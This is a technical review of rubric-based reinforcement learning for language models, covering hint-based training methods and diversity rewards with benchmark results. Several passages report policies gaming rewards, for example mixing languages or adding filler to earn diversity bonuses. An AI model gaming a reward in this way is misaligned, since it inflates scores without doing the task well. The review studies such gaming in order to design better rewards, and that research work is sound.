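With this reward, a large Alibaba model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when it trained with a preference-based reward model. Scoring answers one at a time under the same principles gave 69.4. Much of the gain came from Judgemark, the test of judging creative writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. None of the five benchmarks measured how well the model itself wrote stories or plans.

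In principle, this approach leaves more room for unusual answers. A grader comparing a bus plan with a reminder plan can judge which would get more patients to the clinic, without marking either down for leaving out the other's remedy. The grader can still prefer familiar methods, though. The policy's entropy fell early in training, then rose and settled at a higher level, which Jia and colleagues take as an encouraging sign. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which Zou and colleagues' experiments showed is a poor guide to variety in approaches.

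*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) rewards answers by comparing them with each other and introduces criteria gradually. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers in a group on one criterion at a time. An answer's reward for that criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 1/8. This gives the model being trained a strong signal about the new criterion and less time to exploit any fixed combination of criteria.

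Qwen3-4B kept improving for more than 1,000 steps when trained this way on fiction, but leveled off within a few hundred when trained with a fixed rubric. A GPT-5.2 judge preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model trained with the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred them 70.5% of the time.

In the same study, the entropy ratio on a writing benchmark was 0.93 with the curriculum and 0.73 with the fixed rubric, so the curriculum preserved more of the randomness in the model's output. This is some evidence about variety, but it doesn't show that the stories had more varied plots.

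Because the criteria apply to every prompt, they can't easily require a particular plot or remedy. But the comparisons can turn a slight preference into a large gap in win rates. Suppose a group contains two reminder plans and two transport plans, and the grader always narrowly prefers reminders. The reminder plans will win an average of 83% of their comparisons and the transport plans 17%, whereas an ordinary rubric could have given all four plans full marks. Changing the criteria may stop the policy from relying on a single trick, but the policy still learns to favor whatever wins under the current criteria.

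### Letting the verdicts set the weights

A criterion's assigned weight shows how much someone thought it should matter, not how well it separates good answers from bad ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates the second property with a model from educational testing. If z is an answer's overall quality, the probability that it meets a criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, a is its *discrimination*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality is 0.5 above a criterion's difficulty has an 84% chance of meeting the criterion if a is 2, but only 60% if a is 0.5. The verdict is therefore more informative about the answer's quality when a is 2.

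A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and each round of training updates its predictions with new verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best fits all of an answer's verdicts. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO across four datasets. With two other models, it performed practically the same as GRPO. The typical answer was shorter in every comparison, which is encouraging because other rubric rewards increase length.

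The method could reduce the influence of a prescriptive criterion. If reminder plans and transport plans meet the clinic's other criteria equally often, sending reminders is weak evidence of quality, and that criterion should have little effect on the reward. But if most of the policy's good plans happen to send reminders, the criterion will look informative, and transport plans will score lower. The method assumes a single scale of quality, on which better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. That assumption fits a knowledge test better than a choice between two good plans, and the researchers suggest using several quality scales for rubrics that involve tradeoffs. Their experiments focused on criteria met, grading costs and answer length, not diversity.

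### Counting errors instead of required contents

When a task has many good answers, people may agree more easily on what is wrong with an answer than on what it must contain. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, argue that a rubric based on one reference answer will either be too generic or penalize equally valid alternatives. Their method looks for errors instead. They tested it on *virtual try-on*, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a garment from another picture. The fabric can hang in many acceptable ways, but a short sleeve is always an error if the original garment has long sleeves.

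The grader checks five aspects of each image, such as the garment's fit and the lighting, and lowers the score for each error according to its severity. The researchers first had it list every error, but the lists were too inconsistent to train on. The grader once found no errors in one image and seventeen in an almost identical one. They got better results by having it count the errors without listing them and report only the scores.

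When the garment picture showed the item laid flat, images had an average severity-weighted error count of 5.31 after this training, compared with 5.60 after rubric training and 5.37 after training on a single overall score. The differences are small, and an error count favors a method that trains on errors. The study didn't measure the diversity of the images.

Of the methods discussed here, error counting gives unusual answers the most room. A clinic plan could use any remedy and would lose marks only for faults, such as relying on a driver the clinic doesn't have. But a plan, unlike a picture that has to show a whole garment, can avoid faults by saying very little. For text, developers would probably need to combine error counting with a few basic requirements, such as addressing a likely cause of missed appointments.

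A rubric that deducts marks instead of awarding them can still discourage alternative approaches. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, a web application that runs properly starts with a reward of 1 and loses marks for critical, major and minor faults. The grader uses a rubric to find those faults, so the application can still lose marks for lacking a feature the rubric calls for. Similarly, a clinic rubric that deducted marks for "no text reminders" would penalize the transport plan as much as one that awarded marks for sending them.

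## Using rubrics as temporary hints to widen the search

A policy can't earn a reward for an answer it never produces. If one in a hundred of its clinic plans includes a way to check results, a group of eight plans has about an 8% chance of containing such a plan, so the criterion for checking results will seldom affect training. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which "what cannot be explored cannot be learned".

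One solution is to put the criterion in the prompt. With "include a way for the clinic to tell whether it worked" in the prompt, the policy will probably do so in most of its plans, and GRPO can then reinforce those plans. But users won't supply a rubric, so the policy also has to learn to meet the criterion unprompted. Developers therefore include some of the criteria in prompts early in training and remove them later. Used this way, a detailed rubric can widen the search, at least toward answers that meet its criteria.

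### RuscaRL: a different share of the rubric for each answer

The idea comes from education, where a teacher gives a learner structured help and withdraws it as the learner improves. In RuscaRL, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, each answer in a group gets a different amount of help. In a group of eight, answer number i is written with this share of the criteria in its prompt:

(8 − i) / 7

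With a ten-criterion clinic rubric, the eight prompts would contain 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 criteria. The prompt also instructs the policy not to mention the criteria in its answer. The grader then scores all eight plans on the full rubric. Varying the number of criteria in the prompts makes tied scores less likely.

As training goes on, the method multiplies every share by

1 / (1 + exp(α(t − t₀)))

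Here t is the fraction of training completed, t₀ is the point at which the hints have halved, and α sets how suddenly they disappear. With the usual settings (α = 125 and t₀ = 0.2), the hints disappear abruptly. The policy still gets 92% of them after 18% of training, but only 8% after 22%.

RuscaRL clearly beat plain rubric training on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Model | Untrained | Plain rubric training | RuscaRL |
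|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The largest model overtook OpenAI's o3, which scored 59.8. In creative writing, the benefit depended on the model. Four of the six models gained between 4.5 and 10.2 points, and three of those four were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 37.4 to 38.6, about the same as with plain rubric training, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct went from 74.4 to 74.3. Imitating GPT-4.1's answers raised the Qwen2.5 model's score to 45.3 but lowered the Qwen3 model's to 62.7.

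Keeping the hints at full strength throughout training did much worse than withdrawing them. A similar method called MeRF, which leaves the whole rubric in the prompt until training ends, scored only 36.8 on HealthBench with the 7B model, far below plain rubric training. Zhou and colleagues think that a policy trained with permanent hints learns to rely on them and attends less to the user's request.

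Under RuscaRL, the policy's entropy rose while it had hints and fell afterward, whereas under plain rubric training it fell throughout. The trained model also wrote answers that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Of 500 test answers, 321 were more than twice as likely under the RuscaRL-trained model as under the original, averaged per token, compared with 45 after plain rubric training. This shows that RuscaRL moved the policy further from its starting point, but not that its answers took more varied approaches.

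### Learning from an answer that needed a hint

Hints create a problem for the update. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by an *importance ratio*, which is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability when the policy sampled the answer. The ratio corrects for small policy changes since sampling and is normally close to 1.

Suppose the policy begins a sentence about counting missed visits with a word that has a probability of 0.9 when the prompt contains the hint and 0.01 when it doesn't. The goal is to improve how the policy performs without the hint, so the statistically correct ratio is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.01. This ratio corrects for the hint making the word ninety times as likely, but it also removes almost all the credit for the behavior that the hint was supposed to teach. Words that the hint made less likely can have very large ratios, which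 can make training unstable.

RuscaRL instead leaves the hint out of both probabilities, as if the policy had written the answer unaided. The ratio then starts at 1 and the word gets full credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a true correction, but it worked much better than the alternatives when they trained the 7B model.

| Probabilities in the ratio | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
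|---|---|---|
| No hint in either (RuscaRL) | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Hint only in the sampling probability (correct ratio) | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| Hint in both | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Plain rubric training, for comparison | 52.0 | 56.5 |

Much of RuscaRL's advantage depends on this shortcut, because both alternatives did worse than training without hints. The shortcut makes training partly imitation, in which the policy copies its own hinted answers in proportion to their scores. On two multiple-choice medical tests, however, the three ratios gave almost the same results.

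### RGR-GRPO: rewriting the best answer

A hint can also help the policy repair an answer it has already written. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote seven answers to each question. If the best one met every criterion, the policy wrote an eighth in the ordinary way. If not, the policy received that answer along with the criteria the answer had failed, and wrote an improved version as the eighth member of the group.

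In the clinic example, suppose plan B, which matches appointments to the bus timetable, is the best of the seven and fails only the criterion for checking results. The policy rewrites it to add a count of missed visits, which makes it similar to plan A. Because the rewrite keeps the original approach, this method is better at completing a promising plan than at finding a different one.

The method, RGR-GRPO, passes the probability of each word in the rewrite through a *shaping function*:

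p / (p + 0.1)

Here p is the word's probability under the original prompt. This gives unlikely words more influence on the update relative to likely ones, so the policy learns more from the parts of the rewrite that it wouldn't have written unaided.

The rubrics contain factual criteria, which check results, and process criteria, which check the reasoning. An answer that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward even if it fails the process criteria, so a correct solution doesn't lose marks for using a method the rubric doesn't list. Such an answer can still trigger a rewrite, because the test for rewriting uses both kinds of criteria.

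Bi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Across 12 benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 55.8 with RGR-GRPO and 53.7 with plain rubric training, and the 3B model averaged 45.5 and 43.6. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because plain rubric training used a small KL penalty and RGR-GRPO didn't. The questions also had known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about open-ended tasks such as clinic plans or stories.

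The policy's entropy fell sharply at first but then stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, while under plain rubric training it collapsed quickly. The 7B model also kept its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 64 attempts per question, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from making familiar solutions more reliable.

Most of the gain depended on rewriting only when necessary. When every group included a rewrite, the 7B average dropped to 53.8, about the same as with no rewrites. Removing the shaping function instead lowered the average to 54.5. Bi and colleagues criticize RuscaRL for removing hints on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the policy has learned. In their method, rewrites become rarer as the policy starts meeting all the criteria by itself.

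### RISE-RL: hints about what the policy keeps missing

Hou and colleagues choose hints according to the policy's current failures. For each prompt, the policy first writes eight answers without hints, and the grader checks them against the rubric. The method, RISE-RL, then gives each criterion a priority:

priority = weight × number of unguided answers that miss it

For the four original clinic plans, this gives the following priorities.

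| Criterion | Weight | Plans that miss it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses a likely cause | 5 | D | 5 |
| Present staff can carry it out | 3 | C | 3 |
| Includes a way to check | 2 | B and C | 4 |

The criterion about checking results ranks above the one about staffing, despite its lower weight, because two plans miss it. RISE-RL normally uses the five criteria with the highest priority, but in this example it uses only two because the rubric is short. The policy then writes another set of plans with the criteria about causes and checking results in its prompt.

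The grader scores these guided plans on the whole rubric, and the method keeps only those that score above the unguided plans' average of 0.7. A guided plan that addresses the cause and checks its results but needs extra staff gets exactly 0.7, so the method discards it. One that meets all three criteria gets 1.0 and stays. This filter removes plans that follow the hints but neglect the other criteria.

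The policy then learns to write the remaining plans without hints. For each word, the method calculates the probability p that the policy would have given it under the original prompt, and adds this loss:

−log(p / (p + 0.1))

Compared with ordinary imitation, the loss multiplies each word's effect on the update by 0.1/(p + 0.1), where p is the word's probability. A word with probability 0.01 keeps 91% of its effect, while one with probability 0.9 keeps only 10%. Training therefore concentrates on what the hints added. Plans that beat the average by more also count for more, up to a limit.

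Guided plans never enter the GRPO group, where they can make good unguided plans look bad by comparison. In the original group, plan B scored 0.8 and had an advantage of 0.5. If two guided plans with perfect scores replaced plans C and D, plan B's advantage would fall to −1.7, and training would discourage a good plan because others in the group had help. RuscaRL and RGR-GRPO both have this risk. When Hou and colleagues put guided and unguided answers in the same group, scores fell on all four writing and health benchmarks they tested.

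The RISE-RL experiments used separate models for writing, chat, health and science, trained with rubrics from *RubricHub*. RISE-RL had a higher average score across eight benchmarks than plain rubric training at both model sizes.

| Model | Untrained | Plain rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.1 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

In creative writing, plain rubric training left the larger model's score unchanged at 64.9, while RISE-RL raised it to 71.0. The smaller model's gains were less even, with only 0.1 points on the chat benchmark and 0.3 on HealthBench.

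Guidance also slows training. A training step for the 4B model on writing took 6.9 minutes with guidance and 3.7 without. After the same number of steps, RISE-RL averaged 59.4 on the two writing benchmarks and plain rubric training averaged 57.1. With about the same training time, plain rubric training reached 58.2, which closed roughly half the gap. Training it even longer didn't help.

### How many hints, and for how long

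In a writing test with the 4B model, hinting at five missed criteria gave better scores than hinting at one, ten or all of them. Hou and colleagues suggest that a hint about one criterion depends too much on a single verdict that may be wrong, while a long list includes minor or competing criteria that distract the policy from the task.

The choice of criteria mattered too. On two science benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 63.1 with five criteria chosen by priority, 60.5 with the five highest-weighted criteria, and 59.5 with five chosen at random. Without the filter for guided answers, it averaged 60.4. Plain rubric training averaged 61.1, so badly chosen or unfiltered hints seem worse than none. But most of the difference came from GPQA-Diamond, where repeated tests of the same model often varied by 2 points or more. On ResearchQA, every version with hints beat plain rubric training.

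Hints raised the 14B model's entropy nearly fourfold in writing, to 3.5, and fivefold in health, to 2.5. After the hints were removed, entropy fell while benchmark scores kept improving. When the hints stayed, entropy remained high and the writing score eventually dropped 2.8 points from its peak. The rise in entropy is encouraging but doesn't show that the model tried more varied approaches.

Hou and colleagues decided when to remove the hints by tracking how much better guided answers scored than unguided ones. The gap was large at first but shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria unaided. They removed the hints when the gap leveled off, which for the 14B model was after 80 steps in writing and 60 in health. In health, they also tried other stopping points.

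| Step at which hints stop | Average on three health benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No hints | 70.9 |
| 20 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.0 |
| Never | 71.1 |

The exact timing doesn't seem critical, since every stopping point from 20 to 100 beat both extremes. A simpler rule, which removes the hints once the training reward has risen by 0.1, worked about as well as manual timing in writing and slightly better in science. This rule would spare developers the preliminary run they otherwise need to find the stopping point.

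### Why RuscaRL's results differ between teams

Hou and colleagues also ran RuscaRL, and their 14B model's creative-writing score fell from 64.9 to 42.8. In the main tests by Zhou and colleagues, who developed RuscaRL, no model's creative-writing score fell by more than 0.1 points. Hou and colleagues' 14B model averaged 58.9 over all eight benchmarks with RuscaRL, compared with 67.2 with plain rubric training.

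In the two runs they examined, Hou and colleagues found that the training reward dropped abruptly when the hints disappeared, after about 100 of the 500 steps, and never returned to its earlier level. They suggest that the policy had learned to write for prompts full of criteria and then had to adapt suddenly to prompts without them.

This probably explains part of the difference, but a drop in reward doesn't prove damage, because answers written with the rubric in view should score better than answers written without it. In one of the two runs, the 14B model was trained on chat, and its chat benchmark score still rose from 21.1 to 46.0. In the other, the 4B model was trained on writing, and its creative-writing score fell only from 40.3 to 38.7. The collapse in creative writing happened in a different run.

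Long rubrics may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues' medical rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria, and they asked the model that wrote their other rubrics for 5 to 15. *RubricHub*'s writing rubrics average more than 30, and RuscaRL initially gives the model the whole list for one answer in each group. If ten hints are too many for a writing prompt, as Hou and colleagues' test suggests, thirty could easily produce stories that read like completed checklists. Nobody has tested this explanation by running RuscaRL on the same prompts with shorter rubrics.

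The timing may also have been wrong for these models. Zhou and colleagues set the halfway point between 10% and 30% of the way through training, depending on the model, while Hou and colleagues used 20% for both of theirs. The developers had reported no setting for the 14B model, so 20% was a reasonable choice, though possibly not a good one.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results between these two. When Qwen3-4B was trained on science questions, RuscaRL scored 0.1 to 3.3 points below plain rubric training on all four benchmarks. It did not collapse, and it still scored well above the untrained model on two of them. Like Hou and colleagues, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used RuscaRL as a baseline for a new method. RuscaRL's medical gains may well be real for the models and rubrics its developers used, but the other two teams' results suggest that the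 gains don't carry over reliably to new settings.

### RSRL: weaknesses shared by many prompts

RSRL, the method that Huang and colleagues were testing, appeared in October 2026. Earlier methods treat each prompt's criteria separately. But a policy that omits ways to measure results from clinic plans may also omit them from plans for schools and libraries, in which case three separate criteria would describe the same weakness.

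Before training, a DeepSeek model sorted the criteria for 2,460 science questions into six shared capabilities, such as explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and assessing evidence. During training, the policy writes four answers to each question without guidance. For each capability, the method combines the scores of these answers with the policy's record on other questions, which counts twice as much. It then selects the weakest capability and gives guidance only if that capability is clearly below standard and rarely or never appears in the four answers. The method repeats this check before every update, so guidance can stop for one capability and continue for another.

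RSRL uses the criteria to adjust the model's next-word probabilities, rather than simply adding them to the prompt as hints. It compares the probabilities under two prompts, one with the relevant criteria and one with neutral advice, and makes the words that the criteria favor slightly more likely. The comparison is meant to separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of a longer prompt. Four of the eight answers in each group get this guidance. The method also gives extra credit to answers that do well on the capability the model is weak at, so that the total score doesn't hide the improvement.

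RSRL handles the importance-ratio problem by weighting each answer by

P / (P/2 + Q/2)

where P is the probability of the whole answer without guidance and Q is its probability with guidance. The weight can never exceed 2, which prevents the instability that very large ratios can cause. But an answer that guidance made a hundred times more likely would get a weight of only 0.02. The correction therefore works best with gentle guidance, which can't introduce much that is new.

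With Qwen3-4B, RSRL scored 71.9 on ResearchQA and 47.6% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 69.4 and 45.2% for plain rubric training. On 500 held-out RubricHub questions, the two were practically tied at 55.0 and 54.9. The policy's weakest capability, measured on a set of 128 questions, ended at 49.4 with RSRL and 47.1 with plain rubric training.

It isn't clear how much the guidance contributed. In a separate test on 900 questions, it raised scores on the targeted capability by an average of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the guidance four times as strong increased the average gain to 0.013, but the difference could be due to chance. Yet when Huang and colleagues trained a policy without guidance, it scored 48.4 overall on the 128 questions, compared with 55.4 with guidance. Plain rubric training, which also has no guidance, scored 54.3 on the same questions. It is surprising that removing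 such a weak influence would lower the score so much, and repeated training runs would help show whether the drop is real.

### Hints lead toward what the rubric already lists

All four methods take their hints from the rubric that supplies the reward, so the rubric's mistakes carry over into the hints. Suppose the clinic's rubric again includes "The plan sends text reminders" (weight 5), and none of the four original plans does so. This criterion has no effect in plain rubric training, because no plan meets it, but RISE-RL gives it a priority of 5 × 4 = 20, far above the other three criteria. A prescriptive criterion can rank first because the policy's good plans don't meet it.

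The filter wouldn't catch this. A guided plan that sends reminders and counts missed visits, but does nothing about the bus, would score 0.67 on the new rubric. The four unguided plans would average 0.47, so the method would keep the reminder plan and train the policy to imitate it. RuscaRL and RGR-GRPO could have the same problem, since they also show criteria to the policy without checking whether a good plan needs them.

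Hints don't make up for missing criteria either. Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted half of the criteria from their medical rubrics and trained the 7B model again. RuscaRL's HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 48.1, and plain rubric training's fell from 52.0 to 43.2. RuscaRL still scored higher, so the remaining hints were useful, but its score dropped almost as much.

The modest gains in diversity measured for RuscaRL and RISE-RL could therefore come from a search that only moves toward the listed criteria. The range of answers such a search allows depends on how the criteria are worded. A hint such as "make it possible for patients who depend on the bus to be seen" allows many remedies. But if the model always proposes later opening hours, and those plans meet the criterion, none of these methods encourages it to propose a visiting nurse instead.

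## Rewarding variety directly and starting from different directions

Developers can use the rubric only to score quality, rather than turning it into hints, and encourage variety separately, for example by adding a second term to the reward or giving different instructions for each answer. Researchers have tested this mainly with preference-trained reward models and checkable answers. None of the training experiments below used a rubric as the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about rubric training.

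### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply an answer's quality by how much it differs from the rest of its group. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier that learned from human judgments whether two answers are essentially the same. The reward for an answer y is

R(y) × D(y)

R is the quality of answer y, and D is the share of the other answers in the group that the classifier labels as different from y. Suppose a group contains three reminder plans and one transport plan. Each reminder plan differs from only one of the three other answers, the transport plan, so its D is 1/3. The transport plan differs from all three, so its D is 1.

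| Plan | Quality | D | DARLING reward | Quality minus group average | DARLING reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 1.0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reminders | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Reminders | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Transport | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.37 |

Training now encourages the transport plan and discourages all three reminder plans, including the best one. SPOD, the remedy in *REI*, would have left the best reminder plan's reward unchanged. DARLING's effect reverses when reminder plans become rare, so it pushes the policy toward a mix of the two kinds. If every reminder plan scored 1.0 and every transport plan 0.8, the two kinds would receive equal rewards in a large group when 56% of the plans used reminders.

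Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used a reward model trained on preferences to judge quality. They compared DARLING with plain GRPO and two other methods, GRPO-Unlikeliness and DivPO. GRPO-Unlikeliness raises the reward for improbable answers, while DivPO trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is the most unusual of the good ones. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

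| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (chat) | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Plain GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers, although a measure of varied wording fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. DARLING kept the variety and scored highest on quality. On competition mathematics, a small Qwen model trained with DARLING had a 26.9% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% with GRPO.

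Some of DARLING's gain in quality comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, rather than from the diversity reward. That change alone raised plain GRPO's AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%, more than half of DARLING's improvement. On one set of creative-writing prompts, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost matching DARLING's 68.8%. It did little for variety by itself, giving 2.28 distinct answers. But the diversity reward gave only 3.35 distinct answers when the division was kept, so the two changes work much better together.

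In one test, Li and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for a single place to shop for a leather wallet. Before DARLING training, the model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again. It also justified every choice at length, although the prompt said the user didn't need to hear its whole thought process.

### Odd wording and bad ideas

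A policy can earn a variety bonus without finding another good approach, most easily by changing its wording. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of four-word phrases that appeared in no other answer in the group. On mathematics problems, the policy often raised this count by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy ended slightly below plain GRPO's. On chat prompts, rewarding the phrase count gave about the same quality as DARLING but only 3.59 distinct answers.

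A classifier that recognizes paraphrases makes this trick harder, but the policy can still earn the bonus with a bad idea. Suppose the fourth clinic plan is to put up posters, and its quality is 0.5. Its DARLING reward is 0.5, while a perfect reminder plan in the same group gets 0.33.

The formula can also give a higher average reward to a worse group. Four perfect reminder plans each have a D of 0, so their rewards are 0. Two perfect reminder plans and two poster plans have an average reward of 0.5, even though their average quality is only 0.75. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, criticize diversity bonuses, including DARLING's, for ranking varied policies with poor answers above less varied policies with better ones.

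Multiplication at least ensures that a worthless answer gets no reward for being unusual. Adding the bonus can reward such an answer, but it worked nearly as well in Li and colleagues' tests, with a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers.

### A quality threshold and six numbered roles

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), gives credit for variety only to answers above a minimum quality. Before training, the starting model writes five answers to each prompt and a preference-trained reward model scores them. The threshold for that prompt is

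lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

where α is a setting that developers choose. If five clinic plans scored 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.6. The poster plan, at 0.5, would get no credit for being different, while a transport plan scoring 0.8 would get full credit.

This threshold excludes ideas near the bottom of the model's current quality range, but it doesn't require excellence. A separate quality reward still favors better answers. That reward levels off well above the threshold, so small differences among very good answers have little effect on it.

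The variety reward is the distance between an answer's embedding and that of the closest other answer in the group. A second reminder plan therefore gets almost no variety reward, even if the other plans are very different. In MoDA, the policy also writes each of the six answers in a group under a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The role numbers have no meaning at first, but the policy can learn to use reminders in one role and transport in another. Users can then include the roles to get several ideas or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

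The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts and compared MoDA with DivPO and two versions of DARLING, one of which used the same prompts. They measured variety in chat, creative writing, hypotheses and research ideas. They measured general ability as the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the model gives one answer without a role.

| Method | Average distance between answers | General ability | Quality on NoveltyBench |
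|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.164 | 62.9% | 4.58 |
| DARLING, same prompts | 0.312 | 57.9% | 5.24 |
| DARLING, its original kind of prompts | 0.229 | 62.7% | 4.00 |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 5.47 |

MoDA scored best on all three measures here, but not in every setting. When the model could reason before answering, the average embedding distance rose from 0.174 to 0.695, but quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Quality also fell for one of the two other models tested. On research ideas, the method hardly increased variety, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. Training rewarded something close to embedding distance, so this measure may overstate how much the approaches differed.

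In the examples, training increased variety, but some answers were still similar. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. In another test, the starting model was asked six times for a well-received book and recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six trained roles gave six different titles, but four of the titles contained the word "night".

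Further experiments suggest that the threshold matters. Rewarding only diversity gave the most varied answers, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Summing the quality and diversity rewards without a threshold was hard to tune, because a low weight on diversity had little effect and higher weights reduced accuracy.

The threshold didn't stop every way of gaming the reward. MoDA has separate penalties for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language and for mentioning the role. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the policy mixed languages.

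Mistakes in the rubric would also affect any threshold based on its scores. With a threshold of 0.7, even the best transport plan would get no credit for variety, because the clinic's rubric includes the text-reminder criterion.

### A separate mode for exploring

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Split*, train one model to work in two modes. The normal mode is rewarded only for correctness. The exploring mode gets an extra instruction to try unusual lines of thought and a bonus for words that are improbable in either mode. A cap keeps the bonus from making a bad answer look good or a good one look bad. Each mode also learns from the other's answers, so the normal mode can learn a correct solution that the exploring mode finds.

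They trained three Qwen3 models on 20,000 mathematics problems and compared the method with GRPO and five variants that use entropy. The table shows the largest model's average accuracy on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and GPT-5's ratings of its stories.

| Model | Accuracy | Creativity | Originality | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.9% | 57.7 | 48.6 | 60.3 |
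| GRPO | 74.3% | 55.3 | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 74.5% | 57.0 | 47.5 | 60.7 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 75.2% | 57.9 | 48.5 | 61.7 |
| Policy Split, exploring mode | 71.5% | 62.5 | 55.3 | 65.3 |

The exploring mode was less accurate on average than the normal mode but more likely to find a correct answer in eight attempts (86.5% compared with 84.9%). Its stories improved even though training used only mathematics. Instructing the untrained model to explore hardly changed its behavior, so the model had to learn the mode through training.

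It's less clear that the stories had more varied plots, because both diversity measures counted overlapping words. The results are also sensitive to the bonus's weight. For the smallest model, roughly tripling the weight cut normal-mode accuracy from 56.8% to 49.2%.

### Several answers in one response

A policy that writes each answer separately has no access to its earlier answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give several answers in one response. The reward is the number of correct answers, and a formatting reward discourages repeated answers. If a patient's symptoms fit three illnesses, naming all three earns 3, while naming only the most likely one earns 1.

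The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three tasks, and compared it with a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. On medical diagnosis, a measure of how many correct diagnoses each set contained rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with the new training. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses raised it only to 0.67, so most of the gain required training. In groups of 30 answers, the new model produced about twice as many different diagnoses. It also used 43% fewer tokens per set because it didn't repeat the same reasoning three times.

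The new model's first diagnosis, however, was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. Accuracy did not fall on the other two tasks. On general-knowledge questions with missing information, both models' top answers were correct 19% of the time. On programming problems, top-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, and the average number of correct programs in a set rose from 0.98 to 1.35.

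The programming test also shows that a measure can easily count rewording as variety. It counted two programs as different if their grammatical structure differed. In one example, the task was to write a function that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs converted both numbers to text and compared the lengths, differing only in which intermediate results they stored.

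To apply this method to a clinic plan, developers could use the rubric to score each of three plans, but the scores wouldn't show whether the plans were three versions of the same reminder scheme. Developers would also need something like DARLING's classifier to remove the repeats before adding up the scores.

### Treating the reward as uncertain

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid measuring diversity at all. They start from the idea that a single reward often hides uncertainty about what the user wants. Their method, ROSA, uses several possible reward functions. The policy writes a set of answers, and each reward function counts only the best one for its purposes. The objective is the average over reward functions R, weighted by how likely each one is, of

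max(R(y₁), R(y₂), …, R(yₙ))

where y₁ to yₙ are the answers.

Suppose the clinic's patients are equally likely to be missing appointments because they forget or because they can't get there. One reward function gives 1 to reminder plans and 0 to transport plans, and the other does the opposite. If the policy writes two plans and always proposes reminders, the better plan scores 0.5 on average. If it chooses the remedy for each plan at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one plan fits the cause, so the better plan scores 0.75 on average.

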